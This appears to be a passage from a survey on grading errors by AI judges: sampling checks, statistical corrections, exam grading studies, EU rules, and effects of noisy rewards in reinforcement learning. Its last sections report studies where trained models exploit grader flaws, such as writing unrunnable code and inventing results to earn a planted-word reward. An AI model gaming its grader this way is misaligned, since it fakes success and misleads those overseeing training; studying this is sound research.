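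The October round removed some of the ambiguity. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that 0.5 or more counted as correct. A missing solution now scored zero, while a wrong proof could score below zero.

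### Which answers to check

A spot check should sample accepted and rejected work separately, because the two groups contain different errors. ProofCouncil's model critic made one mistake of each kind in June. It accepted a solution to Problem 8 that the referees rejected, and it never accepted the solution to Problem 3, which they passed. Checking only accepted work would have missed the second mistake.

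Separate samples of accepted and rejected answers matter most on hard tests. If a grader accepts only 100 of 2,000 answers, a simple random sample of 200 will include about 10 accepted ones, which is too few to estimate how many acceptances are wrong.

If humans check only the answers where two graders disagree, they will find many errors, but they cannot measure the errors that the graders share, such as the 57 unanimous verdicts in Grayzel's test that differed from the human ones.

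Disagreements should form a third group, separate from the other accepted and rejected answers. Suppose a second judge disagrees with the grader on 150 of 2,000 answers. A person can read all 150, then a random sample of the other accepted answers and another of the other rejected ones. The corrected score combines the exact count from the 150 with estimates from the two samples. Errors found among the disagreements should not go into the error rate for the rest. If the grader was wrong on 60 of the 150, its 40% error rate applies only to those 150 answers.

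### What a clean sample proves

Finding no errors in a sample does not mean the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three.

| Checks with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
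| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

If a human checks 100 of 1,200 accepted answers and finds no errors, as many as about 36 of the 1,200 (3%) could still be wrong. Finding one error in the 100 raises that upper bound to about 56 (4.7%).

### Correcting a score with 200 checks

A grader passes 1,200 of 2,000 answers and fails 800, for a reported score of 60%. People check 100 answers from each group and find that 3 of the passed answers are wrong and 12 of the failed answers are right.

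| | Answers | Right in the sample | Estimated right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the grader | 1,200 | 97 of 100 | 1,164 |
| Failed by the grader | 800 | 12 of 100 | 96 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,260 |

The corrected score is 1,260/2,000, or 63.0%. Each group's share of the answers determines how much its sampling error matters, so the half-width of the 95% interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.6^2\times\frac{0.03\times0.97}{100}+0.4^2\times\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}}=0.032,$$

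or 3.2 percentage points. The interval runs from 59.8% to 66.2%. It just includes the original 60%, so the check suggests that the grader was too strict without quite establishing it.

The best split of the 200 checks gives each group a number proportional to its share of the answers times $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, where $e$ is its error rate. This is $0.6\times0.171=0.102$ for the passes and $0.4\times0.325=0.130$ for the fails, so the best split is about 88 passes and 112 fails. The gain is tiny:

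| How people use 200 checks | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Check a random 200 and ignore the grader | ±6.7 points |
| Check a random 200, then correct each group separately | ±3.4 points |
| Check 100 passes and 100 fails | ±3.24 points |
| Check 88 passes and 112 fails | ±3.22 points |

An even split is therefore fine here. The best split also depends on error rates that nobody knows before the check, although a first batch of 20 or 30 answers from each group would give a rough estimate. Using the grader's verdicts improves precision much more than optimizing the split does. Without the verdicts, people would have to check about 850 random answers to get the same precision.

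The ±3.2 points describe the uncertainty about these 2,000 answers. For an estimate of how often the model would be right on new questions of the same kind, the interval grows to about ±3.7 points because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The formula is also rough when there are few errors. For the passes, 3 errors in 100 checks are compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, or from 7 to about 100 wrong passes in the whole test.

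All this assumes that the human checkers are right. They nearly always will be for an integer answer with a reliable key. But if they misjudge 5% of proofs, as in the Open Proof Corpus, they would on average call about 5 of the 100 passes wrong even if all 100 were right, so the 3 "wrong passes" could all be human mistakes.

A second person should therefore read every proof on which the first reader and the grader disagree, only 15 here. Some of the 12 "wrong fails" may be flawed proofs whose errors the first reader missed. Missed errors explained 9 of the 20 disputed rejections that Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed. But rereading only the disagreements can favour the grader, because it never reveals mistakes that the first reader and the grader share. The second person should also read a few randomly chosen proofs on which the first reader and the grader agreed.

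### Reusing error rates measured elsewhere

Sometimes nobody can check the new answers, but people have already labelled an older set that the same grader marked. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works here:

$$\text{true score}=\frac{\text{reported score}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of wrong work that the grader rejects. The formula is the first section's equation for the reported score, solved for the true score. Its denominator is Youden's index, $J$.

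In the example above, the estimated sensitivity is 1,164/1,260, or 92.4%. Of the 740 wrong answers, the grader rejected 704, so the specificity is 95.1%. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.600+0.951-1}{0.924+0.951-1}=0.63,$$

the same as the direct count. So the formula adds nothing when people have checked a random sample of the answers in question.

The sample is half passes and half fails, while the full test is 60% passes, so the sample counts have to be scaled up to all passes and all fails before calculating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The 200 checked answers include 109 right ones, of which the grader passed 97, and 91 wrong ones, of which it failed 88. Without scaling, these counts give a sensitivity of 89.0%, a specificity of 96.7% and a corrected score of 66.2%, which is 3 points too high.

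*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. The method was tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

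A corrected judge can still be less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared averaging a set of human labels with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that grades an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge can be more precise only when both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

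Sampling by the grader's verdict largely avoids this problem. If the grader is weak, the answers it marks right and the answers it marks wrong contain similar shares of right answers, and the estimate is about as precise as one that ignores the grader. In the worked example, checking answers from the test itself gives ±3.7 points. Lee and colleagues' formula gives about ±4.6 points with 200 labels from a separate set that has the same share of right answers as the test.

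### When the correction fails

Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that the variance grows as $1/J^2$. In Li and colleagues' test, general-verifier accepted 42% of wrong answers and rejected 12% of right ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.46. Its interval would be nearly twice as wide as that of a judge with a $J$ of 0.88. If $J$ is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its score gives no information about how many answers are right and can't be corrected.

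The formula can also return impossible values. Suppose a model scores 3% on a very hard test, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and an estimated false-positive rate of 4%. The corrected score is $(0.03-0.04)/(0.90-0.04)$, or −1.2%. The estimated false-positive rate is probably too high.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, one specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no defects in one batch of work, so the corrected defect rate could not be above zero, although human review had confirmed 23 defects. Checking a random sample of the unflagged work by hand can reveal missed defects, but no formula can recover them from the judge's verdicts alone.

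A more common problem is that the error rates do not carry over to the new answers. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own, so error rates measured on o3's proofs would be wrong for Gemini's. Suppose a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers in the old set but accepts 15% of a new model's, and accepts 90% of correct answers in both. If half the new answers are correct, the reported score is 52.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 55.9%, which is further from the true 50%.

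### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method that also works for marks. It takes the grader's average over all the work and adds the average difference between the human and automatic marks on a random sample:

$$\text{corrected average}=\text{grader's average on all work}+\text{average of (human}-\text{grader) on the sample}.$$

For example, a judge gives 1,000 proofs an average of 3.8 out of 7. People mark a random 100 of them and give 0.5 marks less than the judge on average, so the corrected average is 3.3. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 marks, the 95% interval is about ±0.24. If we used only the human marks, and they had a standard deviation of 2.8, the interval would be ±0.55.

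This works even if the judge is inaccurate. A consistently generous judge is as useful as an unbiased one, because the subtraction removes the bias. An erratic judge widens the interval and can make it wider than it would be with human marks alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that avoids much of this widening. It estimates the mark people tend to give for each mark the judge gives, then uses that estimate in place of the judge's mark.

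For pass-or-fail verdicts, the method gives the same result as the worked example. Wrong fails make up $0.4\times0.12$, or 4.8%, of all answers, and wrong passes make up $0.6\times0.03$, or 1.8%. The average difference is therefore +3.0 points, which raises the score from 60% to 63%.

Prediction-powered inference can go wrong when the human-graded sample comes from a different set than the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues studied a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. On a labelled set where 75% of answers are right, its two kinds of error cancel, so the average difference between its grades and the human grades is zero. On a new test where 50% are right, the judge accepts 60%, and prediction-powered inference leaves that score unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50% because it uses the two error rates separately.

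The choice of method therefore depends mainly on where the human labels come from:

| Human labels | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample of the same work | Count passes and fails separately | The sample is random within each group |
| Marks on a random sample of the same work | Prediction-powered inference | The judge's errors vary less than the marks |
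| Verdicts on an older set with a different share of right answers | Rogan–Gladen | The judge's two error rates have not changed |

The third method needs the strongest assumption, so even a small check of the new answers is worth making before relying on it.

### Hiding the grader's verdict

People who know the grader's verdict may be more likely to agree with it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people's labels towards that verdict.

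The form should therefore hide the verdict, the judge's explanation and the name of the model that produced the answer. The two samples should also be mixed in random order, because someone who receives a folder of 100 rejected proofs knows what the grader decided.

The second reader should not see the first reader's notes until after giving a verdict. Schmitt and colleagues saw a similar problem with model critics. One critic followed a proof of Problem 10 through several rounds of revision and accepted seven versions. A new critic with no memory of the earlier rounds rejected all seven, and the referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. The same may apply to people, so someone who has helped repair a proof is a doubtful choice to judge it.

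### Several answers to the same problem

Grading errors tend to cluster by problem. If an answer key is wrong or uses notation the parser cannot read, the grader may reject every right answer to that problem. Checking ten answers to that problem then gives little more information than checking one.

If each problem in the sample contributes $m$ answers, and errors on the same problem have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about

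$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 100 rejected answers in the worked example came from 20 problems, five from each, and the correlation was 0.5. The factor would be 3, so the 100 checks would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the part of the interval that comes from the fails would be 1.7 times as wide.

It is better to check one answer from each of 100 problems. But choosing the problems with equal probability gives too little weight to problems with many rejections. Weighting each checked answer by the number of rejected answers to its problem corrects this.

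When the sample does contain several answers per problem, a bootstrap can estimate the interval. The program draws whole problems at random with replacement, keeps all of each problem's answers and checks, and recalculates the corrected score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 82 scientific papers instead of problems, and also varies the judge's error rates in each of its 10,000 repetitions. Varying the error rates matters because people had checked the judge on only 164 pairs of review comments, and the study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs.

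### When to repeat the check

A spot check applies to one version of the grader and one kind of work. It needs repeating after any change to the judge model, the prompt, the parser or the answer key, and when a new model's answers arrive, since they may be in a different format or contain subtler errors.

A small sample is often enough to detect a large change. If 3% of passes were wrong before and a new check of 30 finds 5 wrong, chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in 400 tries. Finding none in 30 is less informative, because the error rate could still have tripled.

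After fixing the grader's errors on one sample, the developer should test it on a fresh sample, because the repaired grader will do well on the answers that guided the repairs.

Comparing two models takes more checks than scoring one. If 200 of each model's 2,000 answers are checked and each score has an interval of ±3.2 points, the difference between the scores has an interval of about ±4.6 points, so a three-point lead would not be convincing. Reducing each model's interval to ±2 points would take about 525 checks per model, and the difference would still have an interval of ±2.8 points. If both models answered the same problems, checking their answers to the same sample of problems may help, because some grading errors will affect both scores equally and cancel out.

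## Grading students' examinations

A spot check can correct the average score of a class but can leave errors in individual marks, and a wrong mark can make a student fail or lose a place on a course. Students' work is also harder to grade than most benchmark answers. Students often write by hand, cross things out and continue on another page. They expect some credit for a sound method with a small mistake, and a few solve the problem in a way the examiner did not foresee.

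### Testing a typed formula with STACK

When students type their answers, computer algebra can give partial credit without a language model. STACK, an assessment system that works inside teaching platforms such as Moodle, tests a student's formula for several properties separately. One question in its documentation asks for a cubic polynomial $p$ with $p(0)=1$ and zeros at 2 and 3. Every polynomial $(x-2)(x-3)(ax+\frac16)$ with $a\neq0$ is a right answer, so a single key would not be enough. For the answer $x^2-5x+6$, the tests give:

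| Property | Value for this answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| $p(2)=0$ | $4-10+6=0$ | 1 |
| $p(3)=0$ | $9-15+6=0$ | 1 |
| $p(0)=1$ | 6 | 0 |

The student gets 2 out of 3 points and a message that the zeros are right but the value at 0 is wrong. The message does not mention that the student's answer is a quadratic instead of a cubic. If the student divided the answer by 6, it would pass all three tests and still be wrong, so the teacher should also test the degree.

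STACK's *Potential response trees* describes how teachers arrange these tests in a network of linked nodes. The result at each node can change the score, add feedback and determine which test comes next. In STACK's *Authoring quick start 3*, a student integrates $3(x-1)^{-4}$. The first node tests whether the answer is an antiderivative and accepts any letter for the constant of integration. Correct answers go to a second node, which tests whether the formula is in factored form and gives advice without changing the score.

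The same mistake can deserve different marks in homework and in an examination. A student who forgets the constant of integration in homework may get no marks at first, read the feedback and try again. Students get no second attempt in an examination, so the documentation recommends partial credit.

STACK can also give follow-through marks, which reward a later step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Suppose part (a) asks for the derivative of $x^2+5x$ and part (b) for its value at $x=5$. A student who writes $x+5$ in part (a) and 10 in part (b) has made only one mistake. STACK can substitute 5 into the student's own formula and give credit for the 10, although the right answer is 15.

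Before grading an answer, STACK checks that it can read the formula, and the student can correct any typing errors. This avoids many of the parsing failures that affect benchmark graders. But the teacher still has to anticipate the mistakes that deserve credit, and the student has to type the mathematics.

STACK can assess only the working that a student enters. *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison of Standard Moodle-Based and STACK-Based Step-by-Step Tests* (2026) describes questions with a separate field for each stage of integration by parts. These fields make partial credit possible, but they also fix the method, so a student who finds the integral another way has nowhere to enter that working.

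Sangwin (2021), in *Assessing proof*, estimated how much of a school examination STACK could grade. For the International Baccalaureate, the 2014 version could award 18% of the marks exactly as the marking scheme required. Grading final answers, with the method marks they imply, would cover 37%. Checking algebra line by line wherever that earned more marks would raise this to 61%. STACK now also accepts free text, but STACK's *Assessment of proof* describes its facilities for grading free-form proofs as limited and suggests marking partly by hand.

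### Six models on one mathematics examination

Language models can read the reasoning that STACK cannot. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, July 2026) compared six model configurations with human graders on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The exam had seven open-ended questions, and most of the results cover 28 students.

Each model graded the examination under a strict policy, which required explicit evidence and complete justification, and under a liberal policy, which gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points between the model's mark and the human mark.

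| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, liberal | Total, strict | Total, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

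The liberal policy reduced every model's average error, but not on every question. On Question 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from 2.61 to 2.93. Errors also varied between questions. Under the liberal policy, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 0.95 points on Question 1 and 2.73 on Question 2.

These are large errors. The reported figures imply that the human graders' totals ranged over only about 30 points, so even the smallest average error, 8 points, is more than a quarter of that range. If the totals roughly followed a bell curve, giving every student the class average would probably have produced smaller errors than any of the models did.

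Under the liberal policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on a student's answers also tended to go in the same direction, so they did not cancel out in the total. If they had been independent and averaged zero, the total's root-mean-square error would have been about 7.2 points, but it was 10.7.

Even the best model gave the same mark as the human graders on only 22% of answers, and no configuration matched more than one student's total. Smaller errors did not necessarily mean a better ranking of the students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 under the strict policy to 0.34 under the liberal one.

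Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after preliminary grading showed that the strict one was too harsh. The liberal policy's advantage may therefore be partly specific to this examination and these graders, and trying it on another class would be a better test.

Some models also had practical problems. ChatGPT finished in one attempt, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached a usage limit and needed a prompt to continue. Gemini sometimes could not find the file, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable output only after the researchers split the data into three parts. A few scores were missing, which an instructor could easily overlook without counting the returned marks.

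### Handwriting and confidence thresholds

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of thousands of calculus submissions, found that the remaining errors came mainly from misread handwriting and a few unusual cases in the marking scheme. The teaching assistants' marks remained official.

A grader can limit errors by accepting only the marks that seem reliable and sending the rest to people. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) tested this at ETH Zurich in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*. GPT-5 graded 342 students' handwritten answers using the same marking scheme as the teaching assistants. A filter then compared each mark with the one predicted from the student's other results.

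The prediction comes from item response theory, a statistical model of students' ability and questions' difficulty. The expected score of student $i$ on item $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the student's estimated ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker students. If GPT-5 gives a score of $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the risk is $|s_{ij}-p_{ij}|$. Marks above a chosen risk go to a person.

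| Rule | Marks accepted automatically | Agreement with teaching assistants ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0.85 |
| Accept if the risk is at most 0.3 | 81% | 0.89 |
| Accept if the risk is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.1 | about 30% | 0.95 |

The looser filter would save about four fifths of the marking, but Kortemeyer and colleagues consider only the strictest results ready for real use. They describe these results as having human-level accuracy, but the study did not measure how well two teaching assistants would agree, and $R^2$ does not show how many accepted marks were wrong.

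The looser filter could also be unfair to weaker students. Suppose a student with an expected score of 0.1 solves a hard item correctly, but GPT-5 misreads the solution and gives 0. The risk is only 0.1, so the filter accepts the wrong mark. If GPT-5 made the same mistake with a student whose expected score was 0.9, a person would review the mark. The strictest rule avoids this problem because people review every zero.

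GPT-5 generally could not give follow-through marks. For example, when one student made a sign error and then continued correctly, the teaching assistant gave 2 points but GPT-5 gave only 1. GPT-5 could also miss work written on the wrong page, and the system could not process loose sheets.

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 520 submissions from physics olympiads and a university quantum mechanics course. In the second of two grading rounds, the model's mark matched the official mark on 70% of question parts. Where the official mark was partial credit, it matched on only 33% of parts.

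GPT-5.5 also reported its confidence and flagged parts for review. For the final olympiad selection camp, the results were approximately:

| | Question parts | More than 1 point from the official mark |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence and no flag | 1,724 | 87 (5%) |
| All others | 174 | about 60 (about a third) |

The figures for the other parts follow from the reported totals. Checking only those parts would save 91% of the marking but catch only about 40% of the large differences. Confidence therefore helps decide what people should read first, but it does not make the remaining marks safe to leave unchecked.

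Automatic grading saves less when people review more of the work. In an earlier study, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), Kortemeyer and Nöhl ran the grader ten times on each answer, which cost about \$7 per examination, roughly as much as paying teaching assistants. Newer models may be cheaper, but a fair comparison must include the time people spend scanning, reviewing and handling appeals.

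### One student near the pass mark

In the quantum mechanics examination, GPT-5.5's totals differed from the official ones by an average of only 3.8% of the maximum, but 6 of the 40 students would have received a different course grade. In the national olympiad examination, its top 10 included only 7 of the official top 10.

Suppose 200 students take an examination marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The grader's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 marks. The error in the class average is typically about 0.3 marks, but a student who deserves 52 has a 31% chance of failing.

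Now suppose that a person regrades every script with a machine mark from 42 to 58 and always gives the right mark:

| Mark the student deserves | Chance of failing, machine alone | Chance of failing, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 52 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 55 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

If the deserved marks have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, about 65 of the 200 scripts would need review. Reviewing them would reduce the expected number of students with the wrong result from about 14 to less than one. Reading 65 randomly chosen scripts would give a good estimate of the grader's average error but leave most of the wrong results uncorrected.

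Real errors are less regular. The ETH results included extreme outliers, and a student can lose far more than 8 marks if a page is missing. People should therefore also check scripts with missing pages or unexpectedly low marks on a whole question, whatever the total mark.

A grader may also be consistently generous or strict. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten computer graphics papers marked out of 20. The agent's totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's own marks but averaged 0.68 marks higher. With a pass mark of 10, a student who deserved 9.5 would typically get about 10.2 and pass. AlGhamdi concludes that such systems can assist instructors on short, objective questions but should not replace them near grade boundaries.

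### A procedure for a real examination

1. **Design the paper for scanning.** Put a labelled answer space beside each question, with enough room for corrections. Kortemeyer and colleagues also advise against background grids and suggest pencil and erasers so that students do not have to cross out work.

2. **Pilot the grader on scripts that people have already marked.** Include poor handwriting, unusual methods, partial solutions and marks close to each grade boundary. Have two people mark some of the scripts independently to measure how closely examiners agree.

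3. **Make the marking scheme explicit.** In one question on quantum computing, the scheme gave 1 point for a correct diagram and 2 for a detailed mathematical description. Pathak and colleagues replaced this with five specific requirements, such as labelled axes and a rotation by the right angle. GPT-5.5's exact agreement with the official marks rose from 15% to 45%. The scheme should also cover follow-through marks and tell the grader to send valid-looking methods that it does not list to a person.

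4. **Test the revised grader on different scripts, then fix it.** Pathak and colleagues revised their instructions after studying disagreements on the same submissions that they later regraded, so their improved results may be too optimistic. Before the live examination, record the model version, prompt, marking scheme and review thresholds. If the scheme has to change during marking, regrade every answer that the change could affect.

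5. **Send doubtful and borderline scripts to people.** Doubtful scripts include those with unreadable passages, missing pages, low confidence or different marks in repeated runs. The pilot errors should determine how wide the band around each grade boundary needs to be. People should mark these scripts without seeing the machine's mark, and also check a random sample of the rest.

6. **Allow appeals to a person.** Students should be able to see their script, the mark for each part and the reason for it. The physics assessments in Pathak and colleagues' study already allowed students to request regrading or discuss their marks with examiners. Appeals will mostly reveal marks that are too low, because few students complain about a generous one. If an appeal exposes a fault in the marking scheme, the examiner should correct it for everyone, including students who did not appeal.

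### The EU rules

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk. According to Recital 56, this is because such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems can also discriminate, the recital warns. Automatic graders classed as high-risk are still allowed, but they are subject to requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight.

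The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance classifies AI systems as high-risk if they grade tests, quizzes or examinations that count towards a final evaluation. This includes systems that only propose grades, so having a teacher approve each mark does not by itself remove the high-risk status.

Some related tools are exempt, such as a calculator that averages marks people have already given, or a tool that looks for unusual patterns in instructors' past marking and leaves any changes to a person. An AI second reader that proposes its own mark for each script seems closer to the high-risk case, even if the examiner uses it only as a check.

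These duties do not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports.

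## What grading errors do when the grades train a model

A grading error on a finished test affects the result for one answer. If the grades are used to train a model, the error also changes which answers the model writes next, and the same grader then has to score those.

During reinforcement learning, the grader gives each of the model's answers to a problem a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader accepts every answer to a problem, or none, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

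### How random errors weaken the signal

Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right. As in the first section's formula for the reported score, the average reward is $f+J\pi$. Here $\pi$ is the share of the model's answers that are right, $r$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $J=r-f$ is Youden's index. The average advantages are therefore

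$$\text{right: } r-(f+J\pi)=J(1-\pi), \qquad \text{wrong: } f-(f+J\pi)=-J\pi.$$

With a perfect grader they would be $1-\pi$ and $-\pi$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. Suppose 40% of the answers are right, and a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.6.

| | Perfect grader | Grader with $J=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +0.60 | +0.36 |
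| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.40 | −0.24 |

On average, the updates still point in the right direction, but they are only 60% as large. If $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and the model drifts without improving. If $J$ is negative, as when the grader accepts 40% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, training makes wrong answers more likely.

GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. This division matters most on hard problems. If only 2% of answers are right, the grader in the example leaves about 18% of the signal that a perfect grader would give. A grader with the same $J$ that makes only false negatives leaves about 77%. False positives do more damage here because they give many wrong answers the same reward as the few right ones.

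Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers, $p$, changes over a training run with GRPO:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive and the model sometimes gets the problem right, $p$ eventually falls to zero, so in theory random errors affect only the speed of learning. In experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

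Training can take a long time to eliminate wrong answers, though. Once few remain, cutting their share to a tenth takes about three times as many steps if the grader makes no false negatives, but about ten times as many if it makes some. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments, the score at $J=0.3$ was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

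### How much random error is tolerable

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate grading errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025). They inverted the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which left an average $J$ of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. When they inverted the rewards for half the questions, $J$ was 0 and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

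The result depends on the model. When the same researchers inverted the grades on 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate ($J = 0.4$).

Qwen models may also be a poor test of how much a grader contributes. Lv and colleagues' model reached over 70% when they rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning and did not check the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each problem's text, so it had probably seen many of them before. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause. However, 44 of the 46 studies in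 the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model, so the evidence that training tolerates grading errors depends heavily on one family of models.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) describes other experiments, in which two small Qwen models were trained on GSM8K with random grading errors. The loss in accuracy remained even when the models wrote many more answers per problem. This suggests that extra computing power may not make up for a poor grader, though it does not directly test Rad and colleagues' prediction, which concerns longer training.

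El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which can stop learning before the errors average out. They also left out a common limit on the size of updates, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover about 6 points.

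The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are spread across the answers to each problem. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, inverting all the rewards for up to 15% of problems lowered performance by less than 2 points, while inverting 10% of rewards individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that if a model gets all eight answers to a problem right and the grader rejects them all, the advantages are zero, but if the grader rejects only one, training discourages a right answer.

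### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real grading errors are mostly systematic. A wrong answer key, for example, rejects the right answer every time and may accept the same wrong one every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that wrong keys lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They first removed right answers from the supposedly wrong keys, where the share of right answers was 16.4% in one set. Some earlier studies had seemed to show that models could learn even when every key was wrong, but some of those keys were right.

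The model can change its own format and wording, but not the answer key. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding errors to a perfect grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two models they trained reached about 90% accuracy with the perfect grader.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final accuracy |
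| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning while the model abandons the format |
| Rejects all right answers written in English | A longer delay; one model learned to answer in Chinese |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word | Accuracy stops improving or collapses, depending on the word |

A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative by writing its answers differently, but training won't correct a systematic false positive, because the wrong answers earn full reward.

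The close answers show why the initial error rate is a poor guide. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The model soon learned to give roughly right answers, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. $J$ had fallen almost to zero, leaving little to learn from. When Egashira and colleagues accepted close answers only on one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start but the final result was worse, probably because training pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers.

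The effect of the planted word depended on what else the model wrote with it. One word usually came with ordinary step-by-step working, and final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect grader. Another led the model to write program code that it could not run and then make up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues found that a feature was dangerous if it was common and answers containing it were usually worse than the model's other answers. If such a feature was rare, it tended to die out before the model could exploit it.

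### A better judge that gave worse training

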